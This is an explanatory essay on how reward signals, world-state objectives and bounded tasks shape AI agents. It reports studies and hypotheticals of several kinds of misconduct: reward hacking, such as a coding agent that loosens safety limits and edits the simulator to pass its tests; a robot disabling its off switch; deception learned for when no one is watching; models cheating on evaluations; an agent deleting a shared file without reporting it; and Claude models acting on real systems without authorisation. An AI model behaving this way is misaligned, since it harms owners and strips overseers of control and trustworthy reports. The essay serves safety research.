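Here, training in more worlds adds 40 percentage points to the success rate, and the choice of target adds 5. Such a result would support Silver and colleagues' view that one reward can produce general abilities if the environment is rich enough. If the agents with one reward and 10,000 worlds had succeeded only 22% of the time, varied worlds would have helped very little without varied goals, and the result would have favoured the critics. The researchers should also measure how much time all four groups spend at the charger in new worlds when being there earns reward, because an agent trained on many goals might adapt quickly to new ones and still be worse at the job its owner cares about most.

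One difficulty is that training on a single reward resembles training on many goals if what earns the reward keeps changing, as it did for the robot with the lamp. Researchers could train three groups of agents, changing what earns reward in none of the episodes for the first group, a tenth for the second and all for the third. They would learn how much variation in goals an agent needs, which may be more useful than knowing which of the two extremes works better.

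This comparison wouldn't separate agents that pursue a reward signal from agents that value states of the world, because XLand's simulator calculates the reward from the true state, so the signal always matches the state. Researchers could test for the difference by adding an object that makes AdA's reward input read 1 while its goal remains unsatisfied. They would first have to let the agent see the object work, since otherwise it might stay away only because it had never discovered what the object did. If the agent then kept going back to the object, it would be following the signal. If it stayed away, it might care about the state.

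## What happens when the objective is wrong

An agent can pursue its objective perfectly and still do harm if the objective differs from what its designer wanted. Researchers call such an objective misspecified, and they call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on it in a way the designer didn't want. Every target has this problem. Sloppy work can pass a task's test, a reward signal can rise while nothing improves, and a function over world states can give a high value to a state that everyone would hate.

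Most known examples of reward hacking are harmless, and designers can usually correct them by changing the objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this may not always be enough, and that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if its objective scores outcomes and never changes.

### How much a safe objective must contain

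In this model, a designer has a true reward function that gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. This function is too complicated to write down, so the agent gets a simpler proxy that approximates it. The designer might write the proxy by hand or have a computer learn it from human choices. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

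The proxy scores outcomes, not actions, which is what Marklund and colleagues mean by "consequentialist". An outcome can be a whole sequence of observations, so their model covers more than final states of the world. It also covers tasks, because a test scored 1 for success and 0 for failure is a function of outcomes.

The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a huge blackout rises.

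Marklund and colleagues compare an agent that has the wrong objective with two baselines. Suppose 90% of the policies a household robot could follow are harmless, mostly because the robot falls over and stays down, but only 1% of the outcomes a brilliant robot could bring about are acceptable. An untrained robot that follows a random policy then produces an acceptable outcome 90% of the time. A brilliant robot whose objective is unrelated to what people want does so 1% of the time, because it is in effect picking an outcome at random.

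If an acceptable outcome is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, the untrained robot averages 0.9, called the contemporary value, and the brilliant robot averages 0.01, called the primordial value. A catastrophe is any performance below a safety threshold that lies between the two. On this definition, the untrained robot is safe and the brilliant robot is dangerous because it is competent.

How much must the designer tell the brilliant robot to keep it above the threshold? For a simple case like this one, the theorem is:

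Bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄)

where D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

V† is the safety threshold and V̄ is the primordial value. D measures how far the designer's information has to lift the robot above an unrelated objective. For any one outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in, and p is the highest such chance. (The general theorem adds half a standard deviation to V̄, to allow for variation in how an unrelated objective turns out.)

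With a threshold of 0.8 and a primordial value of 0.01, D is 4.6 bits. If p is 1/1,000, the objective must contain at least 4,600 bits of information about what the designer wants. Suppose the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to finish the objective before anyone knows which one. So the objective must usually rank an acceptable outcome first in every group, which takes 4.6 bits per group.

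If p is one in a billion, the total is 4.6 billion bits. Each choice a person makes between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4.6 billion choices.

### What the theorem depends on

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This seems too pessimistic, because picking out an acceptable outcome takes fewer bits than describing it in full, unless acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare. If one in a trillion is acceptable, about 40 bits are enough. Doing this a billion times would take five gigabytes, which is a lot to collect from human choices but far less than people have written down.

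The theorem depends most on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Real preferences violate this assumption. For example, someone who doesn't want a flooded kitchen doesn't want a flooded hall either. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes form clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same value, but the values of different clusters remain independent.

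They argue that clusters hardly help, because similar outcomes will tend to be attainable in the same environments, which would make a cluster as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. That may be right for small clusters. But "the house is intact, everyone is well and the robot is in its cupboard" describes a huge number of outcomes, and a capable robot could reach one of them almost anywhere. If they all have nearly the same value, p is close to 1 and the bound drops from billions of bits to a few. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how broadly human preferences generalise, which the theorem doesn't establish.

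The proof also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good, and that the agent maximises its proxy with full knowledge of its environment. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the network, so a real system may not be maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether frozen systems are safe.

Finally, the designer specifies the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. A designer who can watch and correct the agent has to judge only the situations that come up. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on this kind of oversight and on agents that ask when they are unsure.

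These problems are not a reason to prefer tasks to rewards, because a task's test also leaves out most of what the owner cares about. If many outcomes pass the test, even a highly capable robot has no reason to prefer the ones its owner would like.

### Why less capability can be better

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, there is some proxy that does better than the untrained robot when optimised by a limited amount. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others.

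Suppose a robot has 1,000 policies:

- In 899 of them it does nothing useful, which is worth 0 to the owner and 0 by the proxy.
- In 100 it cleans the house, which is worth 1 to the owner and 0.5 by the proxy.
- In one it exploits a mistake in the proxy, which is worth −1 to the owner and 1 by the proxy.

The robot starts by choosing a policy at random. Training then favours policies with a high proxy reward but penalises moving too far from that random choice. Each policy's probability becomes proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its proxy reward, where λ sets how strongly training favours a high proxy reward.

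| Pressure λ | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | −0.19 |
| 20 | −0.99 |

If a cleaning robot's objective mistakenly gives the highest score to one policy that doesn't clean, moderate optimisation still makes the robot clean more often, because so many other policies that score well do clean. Strong optimisation selects the policy that doesn't. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping a language model close to its pre-trained version.

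The theorem guarantees that a good level of pressure exists, but not that anyone can find it, and the gain may be small. A designer who looked only at the proxy would see it increase with each row of the table.

### Caring only about the future

If designers can't get the objective right in advance, they will want to correct it later. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that some kinds of objective make this harder. He distinguishes preferences about future states from other preferences. An agent with only preferences about future states judges a plan by what the world is like afterwards, so nothing that happens along the way matters to it for its own sake.

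Suppose a robot's only objective is for the floors to be clean tonight, and there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off at noon, before it can finish. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 80% to 100%, so the robot will prefer to disable it even if it has no fear of being switched off. It is in the same position as the agent that avoided its owner so it could keep collecting rocks.

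If the designer adds human control to the future that the robot values, the robot could still take control now and give it back later. Byrnes points out that this would satisfy the goal "humans will ultimately wind up in control". People want to remain in control throughout, and he says that no ranking of future states can express this.

One reply is that the future contains records of the past. A robot whose objective is for tonight's security footage to show its owner in charge all day might have to leave her in charge. But this works only if the robot can't edit the footage. Editing it would raise the same problem as the photograph on the lens.

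Byrnes suggests that an agent could score each plan both on its results and on how well it fits the idea that humans stay in control. With equal weights, leaving the switch alone scores 0.8 for results and 1 for human control, a total of 1.8. Disabling it scores 1 for results and 0 for human control, a total of 1, so the robot leaves it alone. This depends on the score for results having a limit. If the robot got a point for every paperclip and could make 10,000 more by disabling the switch, one point for human control would not change its choice.

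The designer could put control first and use results only to break ties, but the robot would still need a concept of control reliable enough to withstand its own search for high-scoring plans. An agent that gives weight to control will also make fewer paperclips than one that doesn't, so competing companies have a reason to leave control out of the objective.

Byrnes's argument applies most directly to agents that value future states of the world. It applies almost as well to an agent that maximises a reward signal over years, because the agent receives no reward after it is switched off. A reward defined over whole histories can penalise interference with the off switch, if the designer includes that penalty.

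Animals offer some evidence that a learning system can accept changes to its goals. Animals that are short of salt for the first time will seek out salty water they used to dislike. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* takes this as proof that a fairly simple control system can change what a learner pursues without retraining it. But an animal probably doesn't foresee the change, whereas people sometimes do and act to protect their present values. For example, Byrnes mentions that people with an alcohol addiction may take a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Their friends would welcome this, but a designer would not want an agent to override its own reward in the same way.

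### The case for bounded tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed building a "task-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which would carry out a series of orders that each require only limited effort and resources. Eric Drexler has proposed using a collection of AI services instead of a single general agent. Each service would do a bounded job, such as designing parts or testing them. Both proposals let people look at the result of one job before they ask for the next.

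When a goal has an upper limit, more is not always better. An agent that has to make 20 deliveries can stop after 20, whereas one that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more money, computers and time. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* makes the same point about animals, which want to eat enough rather than as much as they can. It predicts that goals with an upper limit will give an agent much less reason to seek power, provided they are fairly easy to achieve.

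However, a bounded goal doesn't guarantee bounded effort. Researchers usually score an agent on unseen tasks by its success rate, which a robot can nearly always raise a little. Suppose a robot's ordinary plan has a 98% chance of completing the deliveries by six o'clock, and locking everyone else out of the lifts would raise this to 99.9%. If the robot maximises its success rate, it will lock them out.

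The designer could tell the robot to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The robot could then choose either the ordinary plan or the other one, since both pass, so she needs a further rule, such as preferring the plan that interferes least with other people. Writing that rule brings back some of the difficulty of saying what she cares about.

The main objection is that a hard task can call for the same means as an open-ended goal. Finding a cure for a disease has a definite end, but it may take money, laboratories, the cooperation of thousands of people and years without interruption. All of these would also be useful to an agent that wanted endless paperclips. The argument in *Hedonic Loops* covers only goals that are easy to reach.

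Hard tasks are also where people most want help. Marklund and colleagues say that the promise of very advanced AI lies in doing things that humans don't know how to do. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but then she can't say which steps are acceptable.

Drexler's services offer a partial answer. One service could propose molecules, another could predict side effects, and people could decide which trials to run. This is convincing for work that people know how to divide up. When they don't, someone has to plan the whole project, and if an AI does it, that AI has the hard task. Bounded tasks therefore look safer when they are short and easy, but this advantage probably shrinks as they get harder.

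### Does a trained agent want its reward?

The arguments so far assume that the agent pursues the objective its designer gave it, but training may not produce such an agent. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by reward usually won't make reward their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can get only one.

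Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press adjusts the robot's network so that whatever led to the action becomes more likely in similar situations. The network is probably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away. The training doesn't automatically give the robot an interest in the button.

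Later the robot may learn how the button works. If it cares about rubbish by then, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin. So it has a reason not to press it.

Turner accepts that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches the one red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet most people care more about food, friends and love.

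This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. But it doesn't show which of the things that correlate with reward an agent will learn to pursue. It also applies mainly to methods that adjust a policy directly. An agent like AIXI, which explicitly plans to maximise its reward, would still seize the button.

Turner argues that if an agent trains on mazes one day and sonnets the next, a habit of solving mazes helps with only some of its training, while a habit of working out what earns reward helps with all of it. Broad training, which experiments support as a way to make agents adaptable, might therefore make reward optimisers more likely.

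Turner also now thinks direct pursuit of reward is somewhat more likely than he did in 2022, because language models are exposed to the idea of reward in text before reinforcement learning begins, and that training can strengthen the idea. He still doesn't expect models to pursue reward directly without deliberate encouragement. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained Claude on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tests, then gave it access to its own reward function. Claude changed the function in well under 1% of trials.

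That result fits Turner's view, but the same behaviour can have different motives. A model may leave its reward function alone because it cares about the task or because it rarely thinks of changing the function. Similarly, a model may cheat on a test because it wants the reward or only because it wants to pass.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a computer game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but in the test it could be anywhere the character could reach.

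The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill but pursued a different goal. A skilful agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that performs badly in new levels.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more often than a program that just kept moving right. That program got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall for ever with the coin visible behind it.

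Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent got reward for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it usually collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests.

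The CoinRun agent may not have "wanted" to reach the end of the level; perhaps it only had a habit of moving right. The result is the same for its owner either way, and the fault isn't in the reward function. During training, getting the coin and going to the end earned exactly the same reward, so the agent couldn't learn the difference from the reward.

More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to get coins wherever they were placed. Varied training helped less in the maze, where the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

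A designer can also have a person choose the right goal. Armstrong and colleagues' system examined the new levels, without receiving any reward there, and produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose the coin. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals without a person choosing between them.

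These results give some support to training on many tasks. If a robot has to fetch the coin in one episode and reach the end in the next, it can't treat the two as the same goal. But some features are common to every task, such as having someone or something that judges success. An agent trained this way could learn to satisfy the judge, and varying the coins, however much, wouldn't reveal that.

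Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is, in practice, a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a lie earns 1 point when it works and loses 3 when someone notices. If people notice one lie in five, lying earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, so training encourages it. If they notice half, lying loses a point on average. An agent that can tell when people are checking would learn to lie only when they aren't.

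Byrnes concludes that almost every reward function in current use will eventually lead to agents that secretly work against people. His argument, like the coin experiment, shows only that two motives can fit the same rewards, not that training always produces the worse one.

### Agents that take the task too seriously

By 2026 researchers had evidence from leading AI models as well as from small games. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested five of these models on security exercises. It counted a model as cheating when it went beyond the scope of an exercise or broke the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated at least once without being prompted to, and when asked afterwards they called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

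*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats these figures as minimum estimates because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

Agents also cheat outside security exercises. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

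These are some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All of these models had the same tasks, yet the worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. So giving an agent a bounded task doesn't determine whether it will behave well. The differences must come from the models and their training, but the test can't show which part of the training is responsible.

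InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. If that holds generally, a badly written test rewards poor work on one task and can also change how the agent behaves on others.

An agent can also pursue a task honestly and still do harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

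Anthropic identified two problems. The models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It had seen milder forms of both problems before, and in August its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had named one of them, "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

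The exercises are important evidence that an agent can be dangerous without ambitions of its own. They had definite goals and ended within about 34 hours of active work, but their objective was incomplete because the instructions didn't say which systems were in scope.

Better instructions might have been enough for Claude Opus 4.7. When Anthropic reran parts of that model's incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was more worrying because stronger hints that its surroundings were real hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

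In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause, but more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything and extra safeguards are running.

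Neither the cheating nor the recklessness shows that the models pursue reward in Turner's sense. A reckless model that completes its exercise is doing the task, but too single-mindedly. A model that fakes a result might be pursuing reward, or it might have learned to treat whatever passes the check as completing the task. The distinction makes little difference to the owner of the deleted file, but it matters to a designer because hiding the reward signal would help only with an agent that pursues reward.

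### Evidence that would separate the targets

These tests all gave agents tasks, so they can't show whether agents with other targets would behave better or worse. A fair comparison would put the same mistake into each target. For example, researchers could train three groups of delivery robots in the same simulated buildings, with the same network and amount of practice:

- One group gets a series of bounded jobs, each with a test of success.
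- Another gets a reward signal for every delivery, with no end.
- The third gets a value for the true state of the building, with no end.

In all three cases, the objective would ignore damage to other people's belongings. The researchers would measure the damage and record whether the robots stopped when they had done enough and whether they let someone change their objective halfway through. The researchers would have to compare robots that made the same number of deliveries, since a robot could avoid causing damage by doing nothing.

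The jobs should also vary in difficulty. If the robots with bounded jobs did less damage on both easy and hard jobs, that would be good evidence for bounded tasks. If their advantage disappeared on the hard jobs, the main objection to bounded tasks would be right. Training each group to several levels of capability would also test Goldilocks' Law, which suggests that the value to people rises at first and then falls as the robots get better at exploiting the mistake.

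An object that fakes the reward signal, like the one suggested for testing AdA, could show whether any of the robots wanted reward.

Making the test realistic would be the hardest part. When Anthropic tried its newer models in the simulated incident, they took harmful actions only after correctly writing that their environment was a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% figure means for the real world. A robot that behaves well in a test may likewise have detected that it is being tested.

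## How the target shapes what researchers build and measure

The choice of target affects how much an agent has to learn about its environment. A robot with one goal can ignore anything that doesn't affect that goal, but a robot that may be given any of a thousand goals can ignore much less. Researchers have recently proved theorems about the size of this difference.

### What an agent with many goals must know

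In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that how an environment works can be inferred from an agent's choices, provided the agent is good at enough goals. They build these goals from conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require several conditions in order and can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

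The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 45% of the time on a goal that a perfect agent achieves 50% of the time.

Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
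- Press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first action commits it to one button, so we only need to see which one it picks. If the door opens 70% of the time, a perfect robot picks red for k up to 6 and green from 7 upwards. Taking the midpoint between 6 and 7 gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch between 69 and 70, giving an estimate of 0.695. A robot that sometimes fails can pick the less likely alternative only when the two are almost equally likely, so its switching point can't be far from the perfect robot's.

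If P is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that:

|estimate − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The button counts as one condition and each push adds two, one for the push and one for its result. For a door that opens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is:

| Pushes | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51 | √(0.5/45) = 0.105 |
| 250 | 501 | √(0.5/450) = 0.033 |

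Even an unreliable agent must encode a lot of information if its goals are deep enough. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the bound at depth 501 is 0.1, which is slightly tighter than the reliable robot's bound at depth 51.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. If a push breaks the door one time in 1,000, the bound at depth 501 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.002, which is twice the probability of breakage. The robot could meet the standard while treating breakage as impossible, so its general competence wouldn't reassure an owner who worries about rare accidents.

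The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can act optimally for every goal decided by its next step, even though its choices give no bound on any transition probability. If a red and a green button might each open a door, a robot trying to open it in one step only needs to know which button is more likely to work. If it presses red, red's probability of opening the door could be anything from 0 to 1, as long as green's is no higher.

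The theorem assumes a finite number of states, a route from every state to every other, and rules that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

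Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model. They add that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The assumption of unchanging rules fits an adaptive agent poorly. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents that cope with many changes to their environment must know what causes what. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a fan together. A robot can use the switch without knowing whether the fan depends on the lamp, but it needs to know this once somebody unplugs the lamp. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the method behind this theorem needs unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy. It is an open problem how many experiments would be needed if each one showed only a single sampled action.

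### Hidden states and memory

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state, if their failure rate is below one half. The guarantee is weaker for these agents. For the door that opens half the time, the error bound rises from 0.105 to 0.19 with 25 pushes, and from 0.033 to 0.046 with 250.

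This seems to imply that even a blindfolded robot must know its building. The goals refer to true states and the robot has unlimited time, so it can wander at random until it has pushed the door 25 times, without ever knowing it has. Its only real decision is which button to press at the start, and to make that decision it must know how often the door opens.

If the goals referred to the robot's observations instead, the robot might not need to know anything about the building. Cifuentes also warns that the result could fail if slower successes counted for less. Household tasks usually have a time limit, so this extension is less relevant to them than its title suggests.

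Nayebi (2026) asks in *What Capable Agents Must Know* what an agent's memory must contain if it does well on average across goals, but not necessarily on every goal. The agent bets on what it would observe after a given series of actions. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time. An agent that backs the other side one time in ten wins 74% of the time, a shortfall of 7.5% relative to the best agent. A smaller shortfall therefore means fewer wrong bets. If two histories lead to clearly different odds, an agent whose memory is the same after both must make some wrong bets.

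However, the agent only has to remember differences that the bets test. If no bet depends on where the rug is, the agent doesn't need to remember its location. The designer's choice of test therefore helps determine what the agent remembers.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the charger is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive at the junction with different memories. If it arrives at the same step t in each building, then:

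Difference between memories ≥ 1 − 2ε / (ργᵗΔ)

The difference ranges from 0, if each of the robot's memories is equally likely in both buildings, to 1, if no memory occurs in both. Here ε is how far the robot's return falls short of the best possible, ρ is its chance of reaching the junction, and Δ is the cost of a wrong turn. If ε = 0.1, ρ = 1, γ = 0.9, t = 5 and Δ = 2, the difference is at least 0.83.

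The robot needn't remember a map, because a note of "left" or "right" would be enough. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the robot's memory also lets it predict its success at a suitable set of extra goals, someone could reconstruct the local transition probabilities from that memory.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to assuming that an agent is good at every goal. They prove that any imperfect agent that ignores its history and never acts at random will fail badly at some deep enough goal. They prefer to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, because a long task may depend on a single step, such as logging in to a website. This approach suits real agents better, but their main algorithm takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of transitions that engineers already understand.

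### What an agent with one reward can leave out

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. If the environment has n states and m actions, the policy gives an observer who knew nothing about the environment exactly n × log₂ m bits of information. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

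With m actions available in each of n states, there are mⁿ policies that choose one action for each state. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that suits one policy into an environment that suits another. So if the observer has no reason to favour one action over another, each policy is equally likely to be the best. Learning which one is best narrows the possibilities to a fraction 1/mⁿ.

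With 20 states and 5 actions, an agent with one goal has a list of 20 choices, which can carry at most about 46 bits of information, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. An agent with many goals reveals more because it has a separate list for each goal.

This result covers only perfect agents that have no memory and see the full state. An agent may also learn much more in training than its final policy shows. In the rich worlds that Silver and his co-authors have in mind, n would be enormous, so even one reward could require a lot of knowledge.

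An agent with one reward can also plan with a model that is wrong about much of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they give the same result every time the agent uses them in this calculation:

Value of a state = expected reward for the next step + γ × expected value of the next state

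The models need to agree only for the policies and value functions the agent will use. A value function estimates the return from each state.

Suppose a door leads at random to a red room or a blue room, and both are equally close to the charger, so each is worth 8. A model in which the door always leads to the red room gives the correct average of 8. If the owner then asks for the blue room, that room might be worth 10 and the red one 0. The correct average is now 5, but the model gives 0.

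Every additional value function rules out more wrong models. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 10 value functions leave at most 1,000 dimensions in which the model can be wrong, and 20 leave none. This assumes that the policies together try every action in every state and that no value function is a weighted sum of the others. An agent with enough different goals therefore needs the correct model.

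Grimm and colleagues tested the principle in small games, including ones that involved moving between four rooms and catching a falling object. Value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had to be very simple. The researchers think the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games.

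A designer with one fixed reward and little computing power therefore has good reason to let the agent ignore the colour of the rooms. If she expects new requests, a more detailed model is worth the extra computation.

### Designing rewards

People who want an agent to maximise reward must choose which reward to give it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found that, even for simple problems, many rewards can work better than the obvious choice, which is whatever the designer wants to maximise.

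Choosing the best one is called the optimal reward problem. As Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, define it, the designer has an objective reward function that she uses to judge the agent, and she chooses which reward function to build in:

Best built-in reward = the R that maximises E[ objective return of an agent guided by R ]

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, four squares from a charger. The designer's objective gives 1 point for every step the robot spends at the charger. The robot plans only one step ahead and stays where it is if it sees nothing to gain, so it never moves if the objective is its only reward. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 points for each move towards the charger, the robot goes there and stays.

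A better planner can do worse with the same bonus. With γ = 0.9, a robot that plans two steps ahead values leaving the charger and coming back for another bonus at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, compared with 1.9 for staying, so it goes back and forth forever.

| Steps planned ahead | Bonus for each move towards the charger | Return by the designer's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
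| 2 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

A bonus of 0.5 would have suited both robots. The best built-in reward depends on the agent's limits, so a designer who improves the planner has to check the reward again.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adjusts rewards as the learner's policy changes. In one example, the reward first penalises only the worst action. Once the learner stops taking that action, the reward also penalises the next worst.

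The designer can also base rewards on things the agent doesn't see, a case that Bowling and colleagues include in their analysis of the reward hypothesis. For example, she could reward a cleaning robot based on images from a camera that the robot can't access. This would tie the reward more closely to the true state of the floor, which matters to people who want to value states of the world.

### Generating tasks

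People who want an agent to solve unseen tasks need a large supply of tasks. In unsupervised environment design, one program, the teacher, proposes practice levels, and another, the student, trains on them. The simplest teacher picks levels at random. Many newer ones look for levels where the student has high regret, meaning the best possible return minus the student's return:

| Level | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
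|---|---|---|---|
| The student has mastered it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Nobody can solve it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It needs a detour the student often misses | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A teacher that looked for low scores would choose the impossible level, but one that looks for regret chooses the detour.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes training a student program alongside a teacher program that chooses its levels. If neither can do better by changing its own strategy, the student's policy makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible. Regret is the gap between the student's score and the best possible score on that level. Researchers can judge agents by their largest regret without choosing task weights, and an impossible task can't ruin an agent's score.

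But an owner might not choose the robot with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose one robot has a regret of 0.1 in 99 buildings and 0.6 in the hundredth, while another has 0.3 in all of them. The second has the smaller maximum regret, although the first does better in every building but one.

Nobody knows the best possible return on a complicated level, so teachers have to estimate it. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), which builds a curriculum from pairs of tasks and levels, describes using the student's highest return so far as the estimate. If the student has never managed the detour, its highest return is 0, so the estimated regret is also about 0. The teacher may then ignore a level the student needs to practise.

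*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability instead, which favours levels the student solves only some of the time. This avoids estimating the best return. However, a level whose outcome depends on a coin toss could look learnable forever, even though its regret is zero.

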